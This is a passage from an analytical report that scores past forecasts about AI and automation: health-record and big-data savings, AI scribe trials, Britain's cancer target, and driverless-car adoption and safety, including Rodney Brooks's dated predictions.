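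Art Kellermann and Spencer Jones, also of RAND, reviewed the forecast seven years later. *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information* (Kellermann and Jones, 2013) checked each of the conditions from 2005. Most systems could not exchange data, and only 40 per cent of doctors and 27 per cent of hospitals had even a basic electronic record. Many doctors found the software hard to use, and insurers still mostly paid for each service.

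RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise of Health Information* (2013) notes that yearly health spending had meanwhile grown by $800 billion. Spending might have grown even more without the software, so the increase does not refute the forecast. The unmet conditions are better evidence that the savings had not occurred.

Kellermann and Jones defended their colleagues' analysis and blamed the missing savings on how the systems were designed and used. They expected the benefits to follow once the conditions were met. That defence is too generous, because it does not address the criticism that the RAND team left out unfavourable studies. It also makes the forecast almost impossible to disprove, since anyone can explain missing savings by arguing that hospitals did not use the software "effectively".

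Adoption of electronic records came close to RAND's schedule. By 2021 about 96 per cent of American hospitals and 78 per cent of office-based doctors had a government-certified system. There is still no national measurement of savings to compare with the $81 billion forecast.

### McKinsey's review of its own estimate

The McKinsey Global Institute estimated in *Big data* (2011) that better use of data could create more than $300 billion of value a year in US health care, about two-thirds of it from lower spending. Two years later, McKinsey estimated in a new report that big data could cut costs by $300 billion to $450 billion, according to *5 New Value Pathways Fueling the Big Data Revolution in Healthcare* (Pennic, 2013). McKinsey had therefore raised its estimate of the possible reduction in spending from about $200 billion to at least $300 billion before checking how much anyone had saved.

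*The Age of Analytics* (2016) concluded that American health care had captured only 10 to 20 per cent of the $300 billion a year that McKinsey had identified in 2011, or about $30 billion to $60 billion a year. The $300 billion was a potential benefit, so the low share mainly measures how much of the benefit the health system had yet to capture. If it had been a forecast for 2016, its log error would have been between 0.7 and 1.0. The share is McKinsey's own judgement, which no one can check against hospital accounts. McKinsey's explanation resembled RAND's. It said that providers had trouble sharing data and that developers still had to prove that their tools helped patients.

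### What AI scribes save

AI scribes are a good test of whether savings come more easily with AI, because hospitals have adopted them quickly and researchers have tested them in randomised trials. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two AI scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, doctors with Nabla spent 9.5 per cent less time on each note than the comparison group. Doctors with DAX Copilot spent 1.7 per cent less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups used their scribe in only about a third of visits.

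In a 24-week trial, Afshar and colleagues (2025) gave 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system an AI scribe at staggered, randomly chosen times. While they had the tool, the clinicians felt less exhausted and spent about half an hour less a day on documentation.

These results can be turned into a rough national figure:

value of time = doctors × hours saved per day × working days × cost per hour

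If a million doctors each save half an hour a day for 220 working days, at a cost of $150 an hour, the saving is worth $16.5 billion a year. That is close to the $18 billion in Accenture's forecast for administrative work. The Los Angeles trial gives a much lower figure. If a note takes five minutes and a doctor writes 20 a day, Nabla's 9.5 per cent cut in note-writing time saves nine and a half minutes a day, worth about $5.2 billion a year.

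Both amounts are calculated before deducting the price of the software, and neither is an actual reduction in spending. Whether spending falls depends on how the time saved is used.

| What happens to the saved half hour | Who gains | Health spending |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor goes home earlier | The doctor | Unchanged |
| The doctor sees another patient | The patient and the hospital | Rises |
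| The note supports a higher bill | The hospital | Rises |
| The hospital pays for fewer hours | The hospital, and insurers if prices fall | May fall |

The Wisconsin trial gives the best support for the first outcome. Reducing doctors' exhaustion is a benefit and may save money later if fewer of them resign, but it does not lower this year's bill. There is also some evidence of higher billing. The $1,004 monthly rise in revenue per provider at one health system comes to about $12,000 a year. If the same happened with a million doctors, insurers and patients would pay about $12 billion more a year. One health system is a weak basis for a national estimate, but the Peterson Health Technology Institute's finding of higher costs also suggests that the $18 billion in savings Accenture forecast has not reached the people who pay for care.

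### The Topol Review's hours

British forecasters had an easier task in one respect, because they could estimate the hours saved without claiming that spending would fall. In 2019 the American cardiologist Eric Topol led a review of technology and the workforce for the National Health Service (NHS). It estimated that AI could save general practitioners in England 5.7 million hours a year, or about one minute for each of their roughly 340 million consultations.

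Health Education England's *Topol Review FAQs* (2019) calls the productivity figures "first-order approximations". They combine case studies, published evidence and expert opinion to estimate the hours that could be saved if the whole NHS in England adopted the technology. The review's report (Health Education England, 2019) warned that cost savings could take up to ten years to appear.

The effect per use can already be roughly tested. If a note took five minutes, Nabla saved an average of about 28 seconds per visit across all visits. Doctors used it in 30 per cent of visits, so if the whole saving came from those, it was about a minute and a half each time. A saving of a minute per consultation is therefore plausible for a doctor who uses a good tool, though American notes are often longer than British ones. The assumption that every doctor would use it in every consultation is much less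 realistic.

### Britain's cancer target

In May 2018 the UK government announced in *PM to set out ambitious plans to transform outcomes for people with* that it aimed to have about 22,000 fewer people die from cancer each year by 2033. Doctors would use data and AI to diagnose at least 50,000 more people a year at an early stage of prostate, ovarian, lung or bowel cancer. Hawkes (2018), in *Blowing hot air on science*, noted that the claim had made headlines but had a low opinion of the prime minister's speech.

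The target is not yet due, and earlier diagnosis could help meet it without patients living longer. Trendall (2018), in *Artificial intelligence could save lives of 22,000 cancer patients a year*, explains that the 22,000 are people who would otherwise die within five years of diagnosis. Suppose a woman's cancer would have been found when she was 70 and killed her at 73. If AI finds it at 67 and she still dies at 73, she counts towards the target because she survived six years after diagnosis, even though she lived no longer.

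The target also assumes that 44 of every 100 people diagnosed earlier will avoid death within those five years. Survival rates for early and late cancers can differ by that much, but part of the difference comes from counting survival from an earlier date and from overdiagnosis. A fairer test in 2033 would be whether fewer people of each age die of these four cancers. A fall in deaths could not all be attributed to AI, because England is also inviting people with a history of smoking to have lung scans, and that programme finds most of its cancers early.

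## Finding which assumptions and methods failed

A log error measures how far off a forecast was. To find out why, a checker can go back to the parts the forecaster multiplied together, replace one of them with its observed value, and see how much of the gap closes. Logarithms make this easy, because the log errors of the parts add up to the log error of the total:

total log error = activity + adoption + effect per use + value

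A part that was ten times too high adds 1 to the total regardless of the errors in the other parts, while one that was too low subtracts from the total and can hide an overestimate in another part.

### A driving forecast in parts

Few forecasters published both a date and every part of their calculation. The Eno study comes close if we combine two of its statements, that driverless cars might reach the mass market by 2025 and that they would save lives at 10 per cent adoption. A hopeful reader might have inferred that adoption would reach 10 per cent by 2026, though the study never claimed this. At that level of adoption, the simplified formula gives about 1,300 lives saved a year.

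Eno assumed 32,400 road deaths and that self-driving cars would do 10 per cent of driving, but the observed values are 36,640 deaths and 0.004 per cent. The reduction in deaths is unknown, so Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes has to stand in for it. If 47.9 per cent of the cars' miles have no rider, they also drive 92 per cent further than the trips they replace, whereas Eno assumed 20 per cent.

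| Assumptions corrected so far | Lives saved per year | Log error left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,300 | 3.13 |
| Road deaths | 1,470 | 3.18 |
| Safety and extra travel as well | 2,400 | 3.40 |
| Adoption as well | 1 | 0 |

Eno's assumptions other than adoption were, on balance, too cautious, so correcting them alone makes the forecast worse. The adoption assumption therefore accounts for slightly more than the whole error. The uncertainty about deaths hardly matters here, because if driverless cars cut deaths by only 60 per cent, the total log error would rise by 0.45, which is small compared with 3.40.

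Safety and extra travel share a row because they interact. If a checker corrects extra travel first and leaves Eno's 50 per cent safety gain in place, the benefit falls almost to zero (1 − 1.92 × 0.5 = 0.04), and empty driving appears to cause an error of 1.0. If the checker corrects safety first, empty driving adds only 0.08. Neither order is right, so a checker can either correct such parts together or average the two results.

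### A medical forecast with missing parts

In 2005, RAND forecast that electronic records would produce efficiency savings of $77 billion a year, assuming that 90 per cent of providers adopted them. By 2021, 96 per cent of hospitals and 78 per cent of office-based doctors had a certified system. The log error for adoption is therefore between −0.03 and 0.06.

Nobody has measured the national savings, so the calculation can't go further, but we can still tell where any large error must lie. If the true savings were $20 billion, for example, the total log error would be 0.59, and adoption would explain at most about a tenth of it. The rest would come from the effect per use or its value, the reverse of the driving case.

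Even that conclusion depends on how the checker counts adoption. In the Los Angeles trial of AI scribes, adoption in the Nabla group was 100 per cent if measured by the doctors who had the tool, but only 30 per cent if measured by the visits in which they used it. Switching between the two measures moves 0.52 of log error from one part to another without changing the total.

Value is even harder to check. If a scribe leads to higher bills, the saving to insurers is negative and has no logarithm. A checker would have to compare dollar amounts instead, and would need to know how much of the saved time hospitals turned into lower spending.

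### Why driverless adoption was so low

Forecasts of adoption depended on several assumptions, including when the cars would be ready, what they would cost and what the law would allow. Nobody has a tested model of how each of these affects sales, so we can't calculate how much each contributed to the adoption error. The evidence on each assumption still helps to rank their contributions.

Forecasters were nearly right about when the first cars would be ready, but many misjudged what that date meant. Owen Chen of S&P Global Mobility divides robotaxi development into three stages, and the first launch belongs to the first. Companies first show that the cars are safe in chosen conditions, then refine the design until they can build and run them in large numbers, and finally expand to many places at a profit. In 2023, Chen thought many companies were still in the first stage and several were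 seeking scale in the second.

Rare cases are a large part of the reason. S&P Global Mobility observed that cars that drove as well as people could be "confounded by complex traffic scenarios the next minute or the next day". Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about one injury crash every 265,000 miles. A car that made one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles would look flawless in a demonstration, but its mistakes would be 26 times as frequent as those drivers' injury crashes. Google's cars had driven 435,000 miles by 2013, and the human drivers would have had only one or two injury crashes over that distance. That was far too little driving to show how the cars would handle rare cases, even if no test drivers had been ready to take over.

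Regulation slowed robotaxis less than many forecasters feared, at least in the United States and China. Authorities in both countries allowed commercial services, yet the fleets there still number only in the thousands. California stopped Cruise, but only after a serious crash. Europe's stricter rules may have delayed services more. The effect of liability is hard to judge, because a company that owns and runs its robotaxis avoids the question of whether an owner or a manufacturer should pay for a crash.

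IHS also underestimated the price of the equipment. This was partly a result of the other problems, since a company that builds a few hundred cars pays far more per car than one that builds a million.

### How fast safety features spread

The speed of fleet turnover is easier to test, because the Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, has predicted it almost every year since *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2012). The institute counts how many registered vehicles of each model year have a feature, then projects the future fleet from expected sales and the rate at which vehicles of each age have left the road. Finally, it fits a curve to the share of vehicles with the feature and extends the curve to 2050.

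It published updated predictions in *Predicted availability and fitment of safety features on registered vehicles* (2017) and in the 2022 and 2024 editions, which returned to the original title. The table gives each edition's predicted date for a feature to reach 95 per cent of registered vehicles.

| Feature | 2012 | 2017 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 2029 | – | 2035 | 2034 |
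| Front crash warning or braking | 2049 | 2043 | 2044 | 2044 |
| Automatic emergency braking | – | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| Rear parking sensors | – | 2041 | 2043 | 2043 |
| Rear cameras | – | 2039 | 2040 | 2040 |

The 2012 column and all the dates for stability control are based on vehicles on which the feature was standard or optional. The other dates are based on vehicles that have it.

None of these dates has arrived, so the editions can only be compared with one another. The forecast date for stability control has slipped by five years, even though the law has required it on new light vehicles since September 2011. This is probably because Americans are keeping their cars longer. The 2012 edition assumed that vehicles would leave the road at the same rate as in the past, but the average age of a passenger vehicle has risen by 10.3 per cent in ten years, to 12.8 years, according to the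 National Safety Council.

Two shorter-range forecasts that the institute made in 2017 can be checked against its later estimates for 2021. It expected rear cameras on just over half of registered vehicles and later estimated 49 per cent. It expected automatic braking on about 5 per cent but later estimated 18 per cent, which is 3.6 times the forecast (a log error of −0.56).

The 2017 edition allowed for the carmakers' pledge to fit automatic braking by 2022, so it probably assumed that they would act later than they did. A rough calculation would have come closer. If one-fifteenth of the fleet is replaced each year, and the share of new cars with the feature rises steadily from almost none to almost all over five years, the feature spreads to about 17 per cent of the fleet, in addition to the 1 per cent that already had it. This early growth hardly affects the date when 95 per cent of the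 fleet has the feature, which depends mostly on when the last old cars leave the road.

The institute also measured how often buyers chose a feature. In 2016 automatic braking was available on 5.7 per cent of registered vehicles, but only about 1 per cent had it, because most buyers had not paid for the option. A forecast that treated availability as adoption would have been almost six times the true figure. By 2023 carmakers fitted the feature to most new models as standard, and the gap had narrowed proportionally, with the feature available on 36 per cent of registered vehicles and fitted to 28 per cent.

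### From a finished task to a benefit

Human behaviour can also reduce the benefit after adoption. In the PRAIM study, for example, radiologists rejected more than half of the AI's alerts. Forecasts that equated a machine's test performance with its effect in practice did not account for this.

The assumption that saving time leads to financial gain has the weakest support. It held at iKang, the Chinese check-up company, but has mostly not held in American hospitals.

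A related assumption is that one task is representative of a whole job. Halving the time spent on diagnosis saves about 17 per cent of an American radiologist's work, but it saved close to 50 per cent at iKang, where reading images was nearly the whole job. Hinton's forecast about radiologists was therefore much closer to the truth for a workplace like iKang than for the profession as a whole.

### What each method got wrong

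Fleet-turnover models require data on the share of new cars that have a feature, so they work only once the feature is on sale. No driverless cars were on sale in 2014, so forecasters used other methods.

| Method | What it estimates | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up addressable harm | Effect per use | 90% fewer crashes (McKinsey) | 1.1 to 1.3 times too high |
| Expert interviews | Any part | $150 billion in savings (Accenture) | Cannot be scored as a whole |
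| Announcements and investment | Adoption | 1 million sales in 2025 (IHS Markit) | About 125 times too high |
| Curve fitted before any sales | Adoption | 8 million cars ten years after launch (Lavasani, Jin and Du) | Launch date missed |
| Fleet turnover | Adoption | Automatic braking in 2021 (Highway Loss Data Institute) | 3.6 times too low |

Forecasts that added up the harm a technology could address had moderate errors. The Highway Loss Data Institute's 2012 bulletin describes two IIHS estimates for driver assistance. In 2008, researchers calculated that five technologies could address 3.4 million American crashes a year. Three years later, a study of four technologies took their limitations into account and lowered the total to 1.9 million. The method can therefore be wrong by a factor of about two, and it doesn't estimate when the benefit will arrive.

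Expert interviews are harder to assess because the reports seldom show how opinions were converted into numbers. Fye et al. found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The early launches of robotaxis fit this pattern.

Forecasts extrapolated from company announcements did worst. Announcing an early date helps a company attract money and staff, so a forecaster who treats several announcements as separate evidence may be counting the same optimism several times.

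Before a product has any sales, a forecaster has to borrow the shape of its adoption curve from other products. In the Bass model that Lavasani, Jin and Du used, q measures how strongly existing owners influence others to buy, and p measures buying that doesn't depend on that influence. With an eventual market of 80 million cars and a p of 0.001, people own 4.8 million cars after ten years if q is 0.3, and 18 million if q is 0.5. Both values of q are ordinary for past products. The launch date matters more than this nearly fourfold uncertainty.

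These comparisons use one or two forecasts per method. The fleet-turnover model's predictions were also much easier to make, since carmakers already sold the features it covered. The table shows what kind of mistake each method can produce, but not how often each method fails.

### Who paid for the forecasts

Many of the forecasters had commercial interests. IHS, Frost & Sullivan, Juniper Research and ABI Research sold market forecasts, while Accenture and McKinsey sold advice to companies that might adopt the technology. SMMT represents the car industry, and the funders of RAND's 2005 study included suppliers of electronic records. This doesn't show that anyone distorted a figure, but a report predicting that a market will stay near zero for ten years would probably attract few buyers.

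The lack of any penalty for being wrong may matter as much as the funding. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) found that many long-range forecasting exercises had no concrete plan to check their results. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known studies had ever checked. The Highway Loss Data Institute is an exception. The 2017 edition of its forecasts compared its dates with those from 2014 and found that most had moved by only one or two years. The institute works for insurers, who lose money when crashes are more common than expected.

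Academic forecasters did not clearly do better. Fagnant and Kockelman were careful about conditions and cautious about safety, but their suggested date for a mass market was wrong. Bansal and Kockelman's forecasts for 2045 cannot be checked yet. Hinton was a professor who also worked for Google, so it is unclear which group he belongs to.

The sample is far too small to show whether academics or commercial forecasters were more accurate. If academics were right 60 per cent of the time and commercial forecasters 40 per cent, a study would need about 100 scored forecasts from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. This report covers only about ten academic forecasts of driving and medicine, and several are not yet due. Fye et al. provide some indirect evidence from a larger sample, in which forecasts from government documents succeeded about as often as those from other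 sources.

### Studies of forecasting accuracy

Larger studies differ widely on how accurate technology forecasts are, mainly because they define success differently. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior US Army scientists rated them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average rating was 0.76. A forecast counted as true if anyone in the world had demonstrated a finished prototype, offered the system for sale or put it into even experimental use.

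By that standard, a forecast of driverless cars by 2020 was correct, because Waymo's cars were carrying passengers. Judged against those same cars, the adoption forecasts were wrong by factors of 29 or more. Kott and Perconti recommend judging forecasts by whether the technology was ready, because adoption also depends on markets and competition. That is reasonable for an army deciding which research to fund, but a technology's benefits depend on how much it is used.

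| Study | Forecasts | Test of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* | 100 | Panel judged them good and timely | Under 50% |
| Fye et al. | About 300 | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | Same as Fye et al. | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Technology ready | 76% (average rating) |

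Fye et al. found that longer-range forecasts were much less accurate, but Mullins found almost no difference in accuracy between forecasts made 10 years ahead (34 per cent) and more than 20 years ahead (36 per cent). Mullins's result is partly due to the test used, which allows an error of three years on a 10-year forecast and nine years on a 30-year one.

Mullins also compared methods and found that forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time and those from experts 16 per cent. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 document, and success rates among the three documents that used quantitative trends ranged from 20 to 68 per cent. The gap may therefore be due as much to the documents and their subjects as to the methods.

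Mullins's claim that every method beat random guessing is weaker. The test was whether there was enough evidence to reject the assumption that each method was at least as good as guessing. Experts succeeded in 17 per cent of the forecasts tested, compared with 21 per cent for guessing. The shortfall was too small to prove that experts were worse, but it does not show that they were better.

The accuracy of a forecast seems to depend on its subject. Kott and Perconti gave forecasts about information technologies such as sensors an average accuracy rating of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical systems. Fye et al. found that forecasts about computers and autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others. Self-driving cars seem to be an exception, though they combine computing with a physical product that companies must build, insure and maintain.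 Economic forecasts were the least accurate in Mullins's sample, at 18 per cent, which suggests that forecasts of savings may also be unreliable.

There is less research on AI forecasts in particular. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five cases. They judged experts' predicted dates for AI unreliable and found experts generally overconfident. With only five cases, all chosen for their fame, the paper can illustrate such mistakes but can't establish how common they are.

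A newer study, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023), scored political rather than technological forecasts, looking up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Expertise can therefore improve long-range forecasts, but an advantage on one question may not carry over to another.

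The 30 per cent rule can also be a lenient test of timing. IHS's 2014 forecast had a 12-year horizon, so the rule would allow it another 3.6 years, until about August 2029. If the world's robotaxi fleet doubled every nine months from the end of 2025, it would reach the forecast figure of 230,000 by about then. Measured by cars in use instead of yearly sales, the forecast was 29 times too high in 2025, but it could still count as a success under the rule.

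## Testing whether optimists and pessimists erred equally

Most of the forecasts scored so far came from people who expected a lot of AI. Their errors don't prove that sceptics did better, because a forecaster can also be wrong by expecting too little. A fair test pairs a high and a low forecast of the same quantity, for the same place and date, and scores both by log error or lag. Two forecasts with the same log error can have very different absolute errors. For example, a pessimist would have had to forecast sales of 64 cars in 2025 to be as wrong as IHS Markit, which forecast 1 million.

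Forecasts of how widely AI would be adopted need to be tested separately from forecasts of the effect of each use. Someone who expected few driverless cars and a poor safety record could be right about the number of cars and wrong about their safety, and a single verdict would not show that difference.

### What the sceptics forecast

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in *The New Division of Labor* that computers can take over a task once people can write down rules for it. They gave driving in traffic as one example of a task that would be hard to automate this way. A driver turning left across oncoming cars weighs so many things at once that they found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" a computer would need.

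Levy and Murnane gave no date, so we can't calculate a lag for their argument. But by 2010 Google's test cars had driven 140,000 miles, with people ready to take over. Intersections are now among the places where Waymo's cars most outperform human drivers. Levy and Murnane were right that writing out all the rules was impractical, but they did not allow for engineers avoiding this by training software on examples.

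In Scientific American's *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like* (2016), Steven Shladover, an engineer who helped found a Californian research programme on automated transport, expected cars that could drive themselves in every situation (Level 5) in 2075. He thought they might come sooner, "but not by much". American drivers had one injury crash for every 64,000 hours of driving and one fatal crash for every 3.3 million hours. Shladover thought that building software as reliable as these drivers, and proving its reliability, would take basic breakthroughs.

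Shladover's date for Level 5 is not yet due, and the IEA wrote in 2026 that such cars are not currently in sight. His forecasts for the decade after 2016 can now be checked, and the results are mixed. He expected Level 4 to appear in self-parking garages, slow campus shuttles and truck-only lanes, and most widely in private cars on mapped motorways in fair weather. He did not mention taxis in ordinary city traffic, which is where Level 4 arrived. Nobody can yet buy a private car that drives itself on motorways, and Waymo withdrew its taxis from them in May 2026. He was too optimistic about motorways and probably too pessimistic about cities. He did better on Level 3. He thought it might never happen outside traffic jams, because drivers who have stopped paying attention cannot take over quickly.

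Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, an independent research organisation, has published forecasts since 2013, based on how slowly earlier car technologies spread. Automatic transmissions took about 50 years to go from first sale to saturation, and airbags took 25 years even though the US government eventually required them. The table compares his forecasts in *Ready or waiting?* (2014) with those in the June 2020 and 2026 editions of his main report, *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*.

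| Edition | Fully self-driving cars go on sale | Share of new sales in the 2040s |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | about 2020 | about 50% |
| June 2020 | 2030s | 20–40% |
| April 2026 | late 2020s | 20–40% |

Litman made the 2014 assumption "for argument's sake" and warned that the cars might not go on sale until the 2030s or 2040s. But his starting date was at least six years too early, so even a well-known sceptic was at first too optimistic. Between 2020 and 2026 he pushed the launch date back but left every percentage in his sales forecast unchanged. The 2026 edition still gives 2025 as the optimistic date for safe and reliable cars, which suggests he has not revised every part of it.

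Litman expects fully self-driving cars to make up 2 to 5 per cent of new sales in the 2030s. In a world market of 83 million cars a year, 2 per cent is about 1.7 million. That is more than twice the number of robotaxis S&P Global Mobility expects companies to sell in 2035, though Litman is counting cars that can drive in all normal conditions.

Cautious forecasts also changed as people repeated them. Shladover used to say that Level 5 would not be feasible until after 2040, and people began quoting him as saying it would arrive in 2040. Litman's forecast instead became more pessimistic. He had estimated that driverless cars would saturate the market and become affordable to middle-income families in about 2060 or later. The headline of Mobility Lab's *Fully Driverless Cars Will Be Ready in 2060, Report Finds* (2015) gave 2060 as the date when the cars would first be ready.

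### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks published the most useful set of cautious forecasts, *My Dated Predictions*, on 1 January 2018. He argued that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstration, and he promised to review his list every year until 2050. Brooks (2020) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* that an entry can set an earliest year, a latest year or both, or state that something will not happen in his lifetime, which he defines as before 2050.

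| Event in the United States | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Held, unless Phoenix's suburbs count |
| Such taxis in 10 major cities | 2025 | Held |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Not yet due, but likely to hold |
| Driverless taxis in one major city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | 2032 | Disputed |
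| Driverless taxis on every street in Cambridgeport and Greenwich Village | 2035 | Not yet due |

The first entry held only narrowly. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, less than three months before 2021, but Brooks had already written that January that Chandler, the suburb where Waymo was then operating, was not a major city. His 2020 list gives the limit as 2022 instead of 2021, but the verdict is the same either way.

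The entry for 10 cities was more informative. Waymo operated in three cities at the end of 2024 and in about 15 by the autumn of 2026, so it reached 10 within two years of Brooks's limit. The full entry also required cars that people could drive themselves at other times. No company offers such a car, and Brooks now thinks it unlikely before 2050.

In July 2026, Brooks marked his 50-city prediction as correct, about 18 months before its deadline (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, 2026). He expected Waymo to reach 10 cities in 2026 and saw no way for it to grow from 10 to 50 in 2027. Waymo has since grown faster than he expected, but it would still have to more than triple its number of cities by the end of 2027 to reach 50. The prediction will probably hold, though strictly it can't be scored until then.

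### Whether remote help counts

Brooks's forecast for driverless services with free choice of pick-up and drop-off looks like his clearest mistake. He wrote in January 2025 that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years before the earliest date he had predicted. But he does not accept that the forecast failed, because people help the cars.

Brooks (2025) counts three groups of people who help driverless taxis operate. Customer agents answer calls from riders, remote staff tell a car what to do when its software is uncertain, and gig workers go out to fix small problems such as a door left open. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how much the cars can depend on this help. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but sometimes sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe. A backlog of requests formed,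 and waiting cars added to the congestion. Brooks also notes that driverless taxis were supposed to be much cheaper because nobody had to pay a driver, and that paying remote staff reduces that saving.

Brooks's original entry doesn't mention remote help, but by January 2019 he had written that "driverless" meant no human driver in the vehicle, "or even operating it remotely", so he did not invent this condition to rescue a failed forecast. It is less clear that Waymo's staff operate the cars. By Brooks's own account, they give advice, such as telling a car to go round a stopped truck, but do not steer, brake or accelerate.

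In an online discussion of *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), one commenter said Brooks's standard was so ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it. Brooks had cited reports of a remote input every one to two miles, while the commenter had heard of one every 100 miles or more. Neither figure is reliable, because the companies do not publish the rate.

Even the higher rate might preserve most of the economic benefit. Suppose a taxi averages 12 miles an hour and needs ten seconds of help every two miles. Two miles take ten minutes, so a person is involved for less than 2 per cent of the driving time. Staffing would cost more than that figure suggests, because the company needs spare staff for emergencies like the power cut, but still far less than a driver in every car.

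Brooks has also been inconsistent. In 2026 he decided to count services with remote help towards the 50-city entry. By the same rule, the 2032 entry was about eight years too pessimistic.

Brooks has a better defence in the words "arbitrary pick and drop off locations". Waymo chooses where to stop, and his *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* describes a ride in 2026 that ended away from his house despite more than 20 minutes with customer support. Read literally, his prediction may still hold. But for estimating benefits, the important change is that people can cross a major city without a driver, which became possible much earlier than Brooks expected.

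### Why "no earlier than" is easy to get right

A forecast that something will happen "no earlier than 2025" is correct if it happens in 2026, in 2090 or never. A forecaster who gave 2100 as the earliest date for every event could have a perfect record for decades without giving planners any useful information.

Brooks acknowledges this problem. He now calls his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic", yet expects to mark them in the 2030s as "not wrong". His prediction that a public motorway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars no earlier than 2021 also counts as correct, although there is still no such lane. In 2020 he considered adding a colour to his scorecard for correct predictions whose events still hadn't happened years later. A checker can similarly record how long after the earliest predicted date each event happened. The gap was under two years for taxis in 10 cities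 and is at least five years so far for the motorway lane.

A one-sided forecast can still be informative if most people disagree with it. Brooks kept a list of 20 predictions about driverless cars that industry executives had made by 2017. The target dates for 18 of them had passed by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those 18 had come true. Compared with the executives' predictions, the forecast of "no earlier than 2025" was a useful warning.

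A dated probability says more. Its error can be scored as follows, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

score = (probability − outcome)²

Suppose two people in 2018 estimated the chance of driverless taxis in 10 American cities by the end of 2024. One said 5 per cent and the other said 40 per cent. It did not happen, so their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.16, where lower is better. Both could have agreed with Brooks that it would happen "no earlier than 2025", so the difference between them would not have been visible from a forecast worded like his.

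Dates far in the future give pessimists another advantage. Suppose an optimist forecasts that a technology will arrive in 2025, a pessimist forecasts 2065, and it arrives in 2045. Both are wrong by 20 years, but from 2026 to 2044 only the optimist's error is visible.

The two sides' forecasts for 2035 are still far apart. In 2013 Navigant Research predicted that autonomous vehicles would make up 75 per cent of light-vehicle sales in 2035, or 95.4 million vehicles, according to FenderBender's *Autonomous Vehicle Sales to Surpass 95.4M by 2035* (2013). Litman's range for that decade is 2 to 5 per cent. Starting from 8,000 vehicles in 2025, sales would have to grow by 156 per cent a year to reach Navigant's figure and by about 70 per cent a year to reach Litman's lowest. Navigant may define autonomous vehicles more broadly than Litman, but on present evidence Litman's forecast is much more likely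 to be close.

### Comparing the errors

Few quantities have both a high and a low forecast whose target dates have passed. For the adoption of self-driving vehicles, the best pair of forecasts is for 2024. IHS Markit forecast sales of 51,000 in 2021 and nearly 1 million in 2025, which implies about 475,000 in 2024 if sales grew by the same percentage each year. The low forecast came from Chris Urmson, who helped develop Google's cars and then founded the self-driving company Aurora. He said in 2019 that there would be a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years, according to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*.

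The world's robotaxi fleet was below 4,000 at the end of 2024. IHS Markit's implied figure was at least 119 times too high, a log error of 2.1 or more, while Urmson's range was about right. But his range was wide, and he had an extra year of evidence. He had also been an optimist earlier, predicting in 2015 that his son, who would reach driving age in 2019, would never need a licence. In 2025 the World Economic Forum wrote that predictions of deployment had tended to be too optimistic.

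McKinsey forecast that self-driving cars, where used, would cut crashes by up to 90 per cent, while IIHS researchers estimated a cut of one-third. The lower forecast implied that 67 of every 100 crashes would remain, about twice the 32 police-reportable crashes per 100 that IIHS later measured for Waymo.

It would be misleading to conclude that optimists were wrong by a factor of 100 and pessimists by a factor of only two. Because effect per use has a ceiling, a forecast of one-third can never be more than three times too low, whereas a forecast of adoption can be hundreds of times too high. Converting each share into odds puts them on a fairer scale:

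odds = share ÷ (1 − share)

The table takes "up to 90 per cent" as a prediction of 90 per cent and assumes a market of 83 million new cars in 2025.

| Forecast | Predicted share | Outcome | Error in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving share of new cars (IHS Markit) | 1.2% | 0.01% | about 125 times too high |
| Police-reportable crashes avoided (McKinsey) | 90% | 68% | 4.2 times too high |
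| Police-reportable crashes avoided (IIHS) | 33% | 68% | 4.2 times too low |
| Injury crashes avoided (McKinsey) | 90% | 82% | 2.0 times too high |
| Injury crashes avoided (IIHS) | 33% | 82% | 9.1 times too low |

The optimists and pessimists erred equally in forecasting police-reportable crashes, but the pessimists erred more in forecasting injury crashes. The errors for both kinds of crash were much smaller than the error for adoption.

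The comparison is imperfect even on this scale, because the IIHS estimate depended on a condition that Waymo's cars do not meet. The adoption error can also be expressed as a delay, but the error in the crash forecasts cannot, because those forecasts had no date.

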